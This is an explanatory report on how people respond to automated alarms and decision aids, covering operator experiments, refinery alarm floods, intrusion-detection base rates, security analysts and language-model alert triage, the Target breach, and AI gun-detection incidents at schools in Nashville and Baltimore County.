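
Practice with misses did not protect students from following a wrong diagnosis. At the end of the test, the aid raised a correct alarm but named the wrong cause, and 74% of students ordered the wrong repair. The two groups did about equally badly. Most of these students had not checked all the readings they needed, but a fifth had opened every relevant display and still followed the aid.

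*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) also compared people who had an aid with people who had none. It divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second group's aid named the cause of a fault, the third's also recommended actions, and the fourth's also carried out those actions once the student agreed. After a long run of correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly.

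Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every display needed to discover the error, but they spent less time on each reading than students who noticed the contradiction. A plant's records of which screens an operator opened would therefore be weak evidence that the operator had properly checked an alert.

The aids still helped overall. When an aid's diagnosis was correct, students using it identified almost all the faults, while unaided students identified about 91%. At these rates, an aid would cause more wrong repairs than it prevented only if it misdiagnosed more than about one fault in five. This calculation assumes people would trust the aid just as much if it failed more often. It also treats all faults as equally serious, although an aid trained on common faults may be most likely to misdiagnose a rare and dangerous one.

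More recent experiments have used AI in simulated control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared two groups running a simulated formaldehyde plant. One had written procedures for each alarm, while the other also had an AI system that named the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* reports that AI support improved performance and reduced mental workload, but that operators could become less aware of the plant's state as they grew dependent on its guidance. Comparing people with and without advice shows its average benefit, but not how people respond when it is wrong.

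### Alarm floods

Control-room operators may have to handle a detector's alerts alongside many other alarms. In September 2022, a fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, turned fatal. According to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, operators had received 3,712 alarms in roughly the 12 hours before it, and the excess contributed to delays and errors in their response. AIHA (2024), a US workplace health and safety association, adds that as many as 281 alarms came in one ten-minute period, while the investigators estimated that a person can handle about ten in that time.

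In its findings, the board does not attribute the alarm flood to a learned detector. The fire is evidence of how too many alarms can affect operators, but not of how often AI causes so many alarms.

Experiments suggest that operators can handle somewhat more than ten alarms in ten minutes, at least for an hour. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011), pipeline operators worked through one-hour simulations with 15 to 30 alarms per ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports that professionals took about 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, where alarms began to queue. If operators deal with one alarm at a time, 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle, longer than the ten minutes in which they arrive. At the same speed, Toledo's average of about 52 alarms per ten minutes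 would take over 22 minutes to handle.

The professionals responded to urgent alarms about as quickly at high alarm rates as at low ones by spending less time on low-priority alarms. A warning that a bearing may fail next month would probably have low priority, so a busy operator might leave it until much later. Plants could reduce the risk of delay by sending such warnings to a maintenance team instead of the control room.

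Learned detectors could also greatly increase the number of alarms. Suppose a plant has 1,000 models that each check a reading every ten minutes, with thresholds that 1% of normal readings exceed. If each of those readings raised an alert, operators would receive an average of one false alarm a minute. A change in load that disturbed many models at once could produce far more.

The number of alarms may matter even when the share of important ones stays the same. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton and colleagues asked people to pick out target alarms, which made up 2%, 6% or 10% of the total. The share did not affect how well people detected the targets, but the speed at which alarms appeared did. Precision did have an effect in the chemical-plant experiment, perhaps because the students in it could not tell real alarms from false ones.

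Stanton and colleagues also concluded from earlier research that efforts to reduce alarms had worked less well than expected, apparently because they deprived operators of information. But *Impact of alarm management and automation on abnormal operations* suggests that "smart" alarms that take account of the plant's current state may help. Such a system could, for example, suppress a low-flow alarm for a pump that operators had deliberately shut down. In the study, which tested 11 qualified operators in a realistic simulator, the type of alarm management affected both workload and performance.

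### Government guidance and the lack of incident reports

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in plants and other critical infrastructure. It warns that AI may raise false alarms that distract operators, add to their mental workload and lead to further mistakes. It also warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment without it.

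These warnings are based on expert judgement rather than measurements of how often such errors occur. The Berlin experiments support the warning about over-reliance, and the Toledo fire supports the concern about excessive alarms. CISA also notes that developers may struggle to capture "safety-related edge cases" in their data and will need help from experienced operators.

The agencies recommend that staff learn to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. Plants should also have clear procedures for handling wrong output and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The Berlin results suggest training should include both silent failures and wrong diagnoses.

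CISA illustrates its advice with a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days in advance. The company requires that false alarms be rare and that alarms come with enough context for operators to act on them. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in equipment effectiveness. The only risk CISA lists in the example is that staff might replace equipment too early. A real company should also count the failures its system misses, because it could meet all three targets by preventing common breakdowns while missing a rare and dangerous one.

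No widely known public investigation has traced a plant operator's wrong decision to a machine-learning detector's failure to flag a fault. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare. A missed fault leaves no alert in the records, so investigators would have to know that a detector was running and check whether the earlier sensor readings showed signs of the fault.

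## Network intrusion detection and security analysts

Stefan Axelsson predicted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that security staff would ignore intrusion detectors, because attacks make up a tiny share of the activity these systems examine. After a break-in, a company can search its logs for alerts that its staff received and ignored.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

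Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen users and computers that together log 1,000,000 records of activity a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 cases a day, of which two are intrusions. The table applies the earlier formula for precision to these assumptions.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision if the detector finds every intrusion | Precision if it finds 70% |
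|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% |

A detector that finds 70% of intrusions needs a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 71,000 for most of its alerts to be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the hit rate.

Axelsson's site had one security officer, with other duties as well. The officer might have time to investigate every alert at 100 false alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that at a precision of 2% nobody would care any more when the alarm went off. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of plant operators, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm even when half its alerts are real. In the chemical-plant experiment, more than half the students who worked at a precision of 50% or less still acted on some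 alarms. Axelsson may therefore have been too pessimistic about a precision of 50%, but probably not about 2%.

He then compared his requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At his base rate, only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alerts would be real. A few detectors came close to the requirement, including the best signature detector, which looks for patterns from known attacks, and two learned methods that monitored only nine specific programs.

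Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching increase in attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) supports this with a simulation of a large technology company's network, which logged 415,040 events a day. It measured how many attacks each detector found before exceeding a set number of false alarms. Signatures found 73% of the attacks while raising 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when the limit was 100 a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold and the limit stayed at ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks found halved.

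### Why operators rarely used anomaly detectors

Researchers kept reporting excellent results for anomaly detectors, but few organisations used the detectors. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain this in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They observed that machine learning had succeeded mainly at recognising things similar to its training examples. A spam filter, for instance, learns from large numbers of both spam and ordinary emails. An anomaly detector has to find attacks unlike anything in its training data, and attacks have little in common with one another. For example, a thief who logs in with a stolen password leaves different traces from a program that floods a server with requests.

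Normal network traffic varies enormously, even over short periods, in its volume, the length of connections and the mix of applications. Harmless activity that is missing from a detector's training data therefore appears constantly, and a detector that treated everything unfamiliar as an attack would raise a false alarm each time.

Errors in intrusion detection also have worse consequences than errors in most successful uses of machine learning. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can leave an intruder in the network.

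When a detector correctly reports something unusual, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the "semantic gap". Heavy file sharing may break the rules at a bank and be ordinary at a university, and nothing in the traffic shows which rules apply. Spacecraft operators similarly have to work out whether an unusual reading comes from a fault or a planned reset.

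Sommer and Paxson accepted the use of machine learning, but they advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attacks and to understand why a detector works before trusting its scores. The two learned methods that came close to Axelsson's requirement had a similarly narrow task.

### Flaws in test data

Researchers rarely have reliably labelled records of real attacks, so they stage attacks. Some of Axelsson's figures came from an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The evaluators simulated a network with traffic like that of an Air Force base and a research institute, then inserted attacks. The detectors' hit rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks, but their false-alarm rates did not rise. Axelsson suspected that this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks but not the harmless traffic, which also changes on a real network.

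Canale measured how much a detector's results depend on the test. A complete system combining rules, models of normal behaviour and a language model found 61% of simulated attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. It found 57% of attacks in newly generated simulations, but only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

The detectors did even worse on a real log of 1.05 billion login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a "red team" had staged attacks. The detectors found the red team's activity only once within the limit of ten false alarms a day. The log contained only logins, while the simulation linked 35 sources of data, so missing information probably explains part of the drop in performance.

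Harmless data from an unfamiliar source can also cause a surge in false alarms. Canale tested MalConv, a neural network that looks for malicious software in the raw bytes of a file. It flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar programming tools, but 29.9% of those built with an unfamiliar set. The network had apparently learned to recognise the tools. A model that used structural features of the files did hardly any worse on programs built with the unfamiliar tools.

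The test data in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), which studied AI systems that review alerts, had other flaws. The study replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, and sampled 1,247 alerts. It labelled an alert as part of the attack if it matched the attack's record and as harmless otherwise, so any gap in that record would cause real attack activity to be labelled harmless. For three of the 225 attack alerts, the log contained an otherwise identical line with the opposite label.

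Two rules that detect web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in the sample and none of the 1,022 harmless ones. Someone who forwarded every alert from these two rules and dismissed the rest would catch 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. This shortcut would not work on most real networks, where broken links can cause the same errors.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

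In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners from security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor organisations for attacks, and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. Opinion on misses was less clear, with five agreeing that their tools often missed attacks, six disagreeing and nine neutral. Analysts see false alarms every day, but they learn of a miss only if someone discovers the attack in another way.

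The paper's title comes from a lead analyst who put the share of false positives at 99% and added that staff still had to look at them. The interviews showed that analysts used the term for two different things. One was a false alarm, where nothing relevant to security had happened. The other was a "benign trigger", where the rule had correctly found what it was written to detect, but there was a legitimate reason for it. For example, one rule flagged outdated versions of Java, which many companies had. Alahmadi and colleagues attribute most of the 99% to benign triggers.

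False alarms and benign triggers both lower precision because neither reveals an attack, but they need different remedies. A better-written rule can prevent some false alarms. One centre's rule for detecting database attacks matched the words "drop table", a command that deletes data, so it raised an alert whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture with that name. Analysts often need to know about a customer's business to recognise a benign trigger. In one case, they investigated a large flow of data to another company before learning that their customer had just bought that company. In another, they had to learn that a customer's staff did not work on Fridays.

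Analysts' incentives also affect what they do with doubtful alerts. Those who monitor other companies' networks told the researchers that they passed on many alerts to be safe, partly because they feared fines. Some centres judge analysts by how many cases they close, which could encourage them to dismiss alerts too quickly.

Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so most of the complaints concern rules that people wrote. Interviewees gave several reasons for avoiding machine-learning tools, including false alarms and a lack of past data to train on. One said that people do not do the same things every day. Sommer and Paxson had described the same problem with normal behaviour. The interviewees worked mostly in Britain, and the researchers recruited them through senior managers, so other centres may differ.

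### Alert volumes and analysts' accuracy

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted the alerts at a real operations centre. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), they found between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which about 0.01% came from successful attacks, 27% from failed attempts and 49% from benign triggers.

At those rates, successful attacks would cause between two and 13 alerts a day. An analyst who spent one minute on each alert would need 400 hours, or 50 eight-hour shifts, to read the quietest day's alerts. A centre of ordinary size therefore has to filter or group its alerts before anyone reads them.

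The base rate is 0.01% if a centre counts only successful attacks as real events, but about 27% if it also counts failed attempts. Many failed attempts may need no response, but an early alert from a successful attack can look just like an alert from a failed one.

Analysts can reduce the volume of alerts by narrowing a rule to exclude situations they consider harmless. *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that this change is permanent, whereas dismissing an alert affects only that alert. Canale's simulation included a version of this practice, in which the system suppressed rules for users and machines that had triggered them harmlessly. This reduced false alarms but also lowered the hit rate on new types of attack by two-thirds.

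There is little research on how accurately analysts judge the alerts they do read. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alarms from their own security operations centre (SOC). In 83% of cases, they correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a security problem, but they could rarely justify their decision correctly. This figure combines attacks with harmless alarms, so it does not show how often the employees missed attacks.

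According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI investigators, more senior analysts recognise 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of harmless alerts. At those rates, if they read all 24,000 alerts on a quiet day, they would treat at least 4,800 harmless ones as attacks.

### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from Target, a large US retailer, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach from media reports and expert analyses.

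| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Symantec antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install software for sending out card data, and a FireEye detector raises urgent alerts about the same server |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update the software twice, FireEye raises more alerts, and card data begin to leave the network |
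| 12 December | The US Department of Justice informs Target |
| 15 December | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malicious software |

According to Alahmadi and colleagues, staff in Bangalore noticed an alert and passed it to Target's operations centre in Minneapolis, but nobody there acted on it. Bruce Schneier, in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, quotes an investigative account in which the alerts came before the attackers began sending out card data. A quick response could therefore have prevented most or all of the theft.

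The reason nobody acted on the alert is uncertain. It had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that Target's employees could have taken it for a false positive if the system often raised alarms. The staff give no figures for how often it did, so the cry-wolf effect is a plausible but unproven explanation.

Target could have let FireEye's software delete malicious files automatically, but it had turned this function off, leaving the decision to its staff. Experts cited in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the software was known for wrongly flagging harmless data and could interrupt email and web traffic. The same article mentions the breach at Neiman Marcus, another US retailer, where staff ignored almost 60,000 alarms because they thought they were false.

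Target's detector caught the attack, so the case shows how an organisation can fail to act on a correct alert. Such failures fall under h(alert) in the earlier formula for the joint miss rate. The committee does not describe the detector as a learned one, and FireEye's product was known for opening suspicious files on virtual computers and observing what they did. The case provides no evidence about how often learned detectors cause such failures.

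### Language models that dismiss alerts

Some security teams now want language models to triage alerts, which means deciding which ones deserve investigation. A model that dismissed only harmless alerts would solve much of the problem that Axelsson described. But if a model dismisses an alert about a real attack, an analyst may never see that alert.

Recent models have done very well in tests on small sets of alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used one set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified all 50 attacks and dismissed 46 of the 50 harmless alerts, and GPT-5 dismissed even more of the harmless ones. Another set had 35 alerts, five of them (14%) real attacks.

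Tsegai and colleagues made the task harder by having the model search the logs for relevant evidence instead of receiving it with each alert. They tested GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with five common ways of organising its work. With the best one, which had the model make a few searches and decide in one pass, it still dismissed 40.4% of the alerts from the attack. With the worst, it dismissed 70.2%.

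Many of these errors followed searches that found nothing. With a method called ReAct, in which each result guides the next search, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. When asked to review its own decisions, the model introduced more errors than it corrected. It corrected 16 and introduced 79 with one method, and corrected 25 and introduced 132 with another.

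Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, a system in which one AI agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to forward it. AIDA dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts, but the researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on others. It missed seven attack alerts, two more than someone would miss by forwarding every alert from the two web-server rules.

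The table shows what the error rates from these tests would mean at the operations centre that Yang and colleagues studied, where 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks. The last column assumes that the error rates stay the same.

| System | Share of attacks in the test | Attack alerts dismissed | Harmless alerts forwarded | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 0 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0.1% |
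| GPT-4.1, best of five methods | 18% | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | about 6% |
| AIDA | 18% | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 0.8% |

With AIDA, analysts would receive about 1,200 of every 100,000 alerts, and around ten of those would be real. They would have far fewer alerts to read, but more than 99% of them would still be false. The 6% for GPT-4.1 is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm.

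One attack can raise dozens of alerts, and analysts may discover it even if the model forwards just one. Canale therefore counted an attack as lost only if no alert about it remained. In these tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 removed 90% of the false alarms they saw but lost 31% to 44% of the attacks.

The complete Canale system reduced these losses with a fixed rule that sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached them regardless of the model's output. The model lost none of the remaining 25 attacks, but with so few cases, its true loss rate could be as high as 13%. In the newly generated simulations, it lost four attacks.

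Further training did not always help. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good decisions, on a small triage model that had already learned from labelled examples. Before this training, the model dismissed 36% of alerts from unfamiliar types of attack. Afterwards, it dismissed between 43% and 86% across six runs. A second round of training on labelled examples, used in place of reinforcement learning, lowered the figure to 13%.

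A model that filters out 40% of detected attacks along with false alarms could still help an overloaded team. Suppose analysts have time to read only half their alerts and choose them more or less at random, so they see about 50% of the detected attacks. If the model removes enough false alarms for them to read everything it forwards, they see 60%. The same model would cause a team to miss more attacks if the team could already read 80% of its alerts or was good at choosing which to read.

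None of these experiments tested whether analysts would correct the model's errors. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) states that few empirical studies have examined how confidence scores and similar signals affect analysts' decisions.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all of whom had used language models. Most valued the models for routine work such as writing reports but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. As they delegated more work, their concern shifted from false alarms to attacks they might miss by relying too much on the models. They were still willing to adopt the models, partly because of pressure from competitors.

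Checking a random sample of the dismissed alerts would be a slow way to find missed attacks. If a model dismissed 90,000 alerts a day, including four from real attacks, an analyst who checked 1,000 at random every day would find an alert from a real attack about once every three weeks.

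## AI gun detection at schools in Nashville and Baltimore County

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that scans security-camera footage for guns. In January 2025, a student opened fire at a high school in Nashville, Tennessee, and the software raised no alert on his pistol. Nine months later, in Baltimore County, Maryland, it raised a false alarm over a student with a bag of chips, and police drew their guns on him. Both cases led to lawsuits, and a state watchdog investigated the second.

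### From camera frame to police call

The software runs on a school's existing cameras. It searches their images for people and the objects around them, as Griffin (2025) reported in *The Baltimore Banner*. Matthews (2026) writes in *What is Omnilalert?* that it estimates how likely an object is to be a gun, and that Omnilert's monitoring staff review anything that passes a set threshold. If they think the threat may be real, they send the school a notice that can include video and an enlarged image.

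Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023) explains that customers can do the first review themselves or leave it to Omnilert, as Baltimore County did. The county's safety staff then make a second check. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) says the staff either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody should take further action. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only "for awareness purposes". These reviewers can judge only from pictures and video, whereas airport staff can open a suspicious bag.

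Cost was one reason the county chose cameras. A district official said metal detector contracts cost around $132,000 per entrance (WYPR, *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week*, 2023). The three-year Omnilert contract covered every school and cost about $2.6 million, as much as metal detectors for some 20 entrances. The official also said three guns had turned up in county schools so far that year.

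Guns were so rare that nearly all alerts were bound to be false. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the Baltimore County case, published figures for November 2023 to November 2025. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. The district still received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police.

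Suppose "thousands" means 2,000, and that these alerts were the 4% that passed the first review. The software would then have flagged about 50,000 objects in two years, or about one per camera every three and a half months across 7,000 cameras. The district's safety staff would have reviewed almost three alerts a day, and fewer than 20 alerts over the two years required the police.

In their lawsuit, the Baltimore County students say that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. These alerts resemble the benign triggers that security analysts complain about, because the software found something that looked like a gun. But a real gun would have required a call to the police, so precision for real guns was below 1% unless reviewers wrongly cancelled some alerts. The hit rate is unknown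 because nobody can count the guns that passed the cameras without an alert.

### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville and then shot himself. Another student, Antonyous Henin, was shot in the arm and survived, according to WPLN News. The district had invested about $1 million in Omnilert and had used it at all its schools since February 2024, according to Musa's CNN article *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*.

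The district and Omnilert gave different explanations for the lack of an alert. The day after the shooting, a district spokesman said the shooter had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told CNN that the gun was not visible. In a later statement to WPLN News, the company said that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at a different part of the room. The company also said it understood that the shooter had kept the gun hidden until he reached the cafeteria and began shooting.

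A sharper camera or a better detector might have found the pistol if it was in the picture but too small to recognise, but not if it was never in the picture.

Omnilert argues that later alerts show the system was working. When police officers drew their guns after the shooting, the software detected the guns on several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria. This is good evidence that the software was running and could recognise a gun in that room, but it does not rule out the district's explanation, because the officers may have stood closer to the camera or held their guns more visibly than the shooter did.

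Camera coverage limits the whole system, however accurate the software is:

share of gun incidents with an alert = C × V × H

Here C is the share of incidents that happen in front of a camera with the software, V is the share of those in which the gun is visible, and H is the share of visible guns that the software detects. If C is 25%, V is 50% and H is 90%, the school would receive an alert in only about 11% of incidents. A buyer who knows only H could therefore greatly overestimate the protection. A district can raise C by covering the busiest places first.

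An alert may also come too late. Fraser told CNN that the software detects a visible gun in less than a second and an emergency response usually begins in less than 20 seconds. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that shooters usually hide a gun until shortly before they use it, which leaves almost no time to intervene. Even a well-placed camera might therefore not have prevented the first shots at Antioch, although an alert could have shown police where the shooter was.

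The system could help more when an attacker carries a gun openly through the building. The Nashville district said the system would have raised an alert in the 2023 shooting at the Covenant School, a private school in the same city. No test supports that claim. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, who studies firearm injuries at the University of Michigan, told CNN that no data show that gun-detection software prevents school shootings.

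#### The injured student's lawsuit

In May 2026, Henin sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, Henin alleges that the software was operating but failed to identify the handgun before the first shots. Henin also accuses Omnilert of not adequately explaining how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the software. No court has ruled on these allegations. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes the case as one of the first major legal challenges over AI gun detection in American schools.

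Omnilert told WPLN News that its software "did not malfunction in any way" and that the district had decided which cameras to use. Henin's lawyer argues that the company changed its website marketing after the shooting. The pistol's location could matter to the case. What Omnilert had told the district about distance would be relevant if the pistol was visible but too far away, and the choice of cameras would be relevant if the camera pointed elsewhere.

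#### Whether anyone relied on the silence

The district, Omnilert and Henin's lawyer have not publicly mentioned any teacher, guard or police officer who acted differently because the system gave no alert. If the shooter hid the pistol until he fired, staff had no earlier warning sign that the lack of an alert could have led them to dismiss.

A district can also rely on a detector by deciding that it does not need other precautions. Nashville began installing walk-through weapon scanners from another company, Evolv, at Antioch just after the shooting, and now has them in all its middle and high schools. But there is no evidence that it had gone without scanners because it trusted Omnilert, so the detector's miss is documented but over-reliance by the district is not.

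### The false alarm at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. The school district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
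| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen told Griffin that several officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the Doritos bag.

Omnilert's reviewers had made the first human error. A company spokesman told Griffin that they forwarded the image within seconds because it "closely resembled a gun being held". Omnilert's reviewers filter out 96% of what the software flags, so they do not approve everything they see. The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, so the pictures and video were enough to clear Allen.

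#### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The principal called the school's police officer 11 minutes after the reviewers cancelled the alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's report found that 15 people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation.

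The principal told the investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police before noticing the cancellation. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds. A second check would have helped only if the principal had reached the safety staff before calling the police.

Accounts differ on whether the principal broke the rules. Griffin reported two days after the incident that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's police officer. Six days later, the district stressed in a statement that staff must follow established protocols and that administrators with concerns should contact senior safety or school officials directly. The principal may not have known this. The investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm this because the district provided no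 attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

The principal treated this alert as a real threat although fewer than 1% of alerts had required the police, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. Principals may see too few alerts to learn how often they are false. If the district's 165 schools shared 2,000 alerts equally over two years, each would have had about one every two months. A principal who believes a student may have a gun also has a strong reason to call the police, because ignoring a real gun could lead to deaths.

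The cancellation no longer protected the students once the principal had reported the alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's finding that the district loses control of alert notifications when police become involved. According to the students' lawsuit, as described in Simpson's *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (2026), the responding officers had not seen the cancellation. After the searches, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert."

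The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators in November 2025.

#### The bag, the hand and the training data

The inspector general and Omnilert disagree about what the software reacted to. The inspector general's report says the software reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and did not detect a bag as a threat. The report also describes an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers, near the hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way Allen held it. The AI Incident Database quotes Allen as saying "it was two hands and one finger out".

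These accounts partly agree, because all of them mention how Allen held his hands. Matthews adds that the inspector general also cited the object's reflective properties, so the bag may have contributed to the alert. Engineers could test this by running the software on the same image with the bag edited out, then with the hand in a different position, but no such test is public.

The public record also does not show that skewed training data caused the error at either school. Neither the company's explanations nor the inspector general's published findings describe the images Omnilert used to train the software. At Antioch, no detector could have found a pistol that was outside the picture. At Kenwood, a shortage of training images of students holding snacks could have contributed, but so could a low threshold or an image that closely resembled one of a gun. Omnilert's human reviewers made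 the same mistake as the software, which suggests that the image was ambiguous. The spokesman said it still looked like a gun to most people, but Allen, who saw it that evening, said it looked like a bag of chips.

Allen's family suspected racial bias because he is Black. According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias" because it considers moving objects rather than a person's race or gender. But software that receives no information about race can still make more errors on images of people with darker skin, for example if a camera shows their hands less clearly. Investigators could check for this by comparing false-alarm rates for students of different races.

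#### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, Allen and the three friends who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They allege that police ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them unlawfully. They also accuse Omnilert of negligence and school officials of failing to put adequate procedures in place, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes the complaint's claim that there were "no standards or protocols" to protect students against false alerts.

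According to the complaint, the principal sent a screenshot of the original alert to the school's police officer without checking whether the alert was still active. A screenshot does not update when someone cancels an alert. If the allegation is true, the screenshot showed everyone who received it the image that caused the alarm, but not the decision that there was no gun.

*Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026) alleges that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. Fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required the police, so that score could be well calibrated only if no more than about one alert in 90 scored that high. Otherwise, the score greatly overstated the danger, as scores from classifiers trained on balanced data often do. It is not clear whether the score influenced the principal.

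The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Their lawyers also recommend that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert. These measures could have stopped the response at Kenwood even after the principal's call.

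Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. The school district and police have defended the first review but acknowledged problems with the cancellation. A system that sends people so many false alarms depends on every recipient learning of a cancellation before acting.

### Fewer recipients in Charles County

Charles County, also in Maryland, installed Omnilert in 2023 but sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, the school district's director of safety and security, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that sending alerts to fewer people can prevent miscommunication. His team reviews each alert before involving the police. In most cases, he can send the principal a picture of the student, ask who it is and contact the parents if, for example, the student was playing with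 a toy weapon.

The more people who receive a cancelled alert, the more likely it is that someone will call the police by mistake. Suppose each recipient of a cancelled alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overlooking the cancellation and calling the police. On average, 2,000 cancelled alerts would then lead to about three mistaken calls if each went to 15 people, and 0.6 if each went to three.

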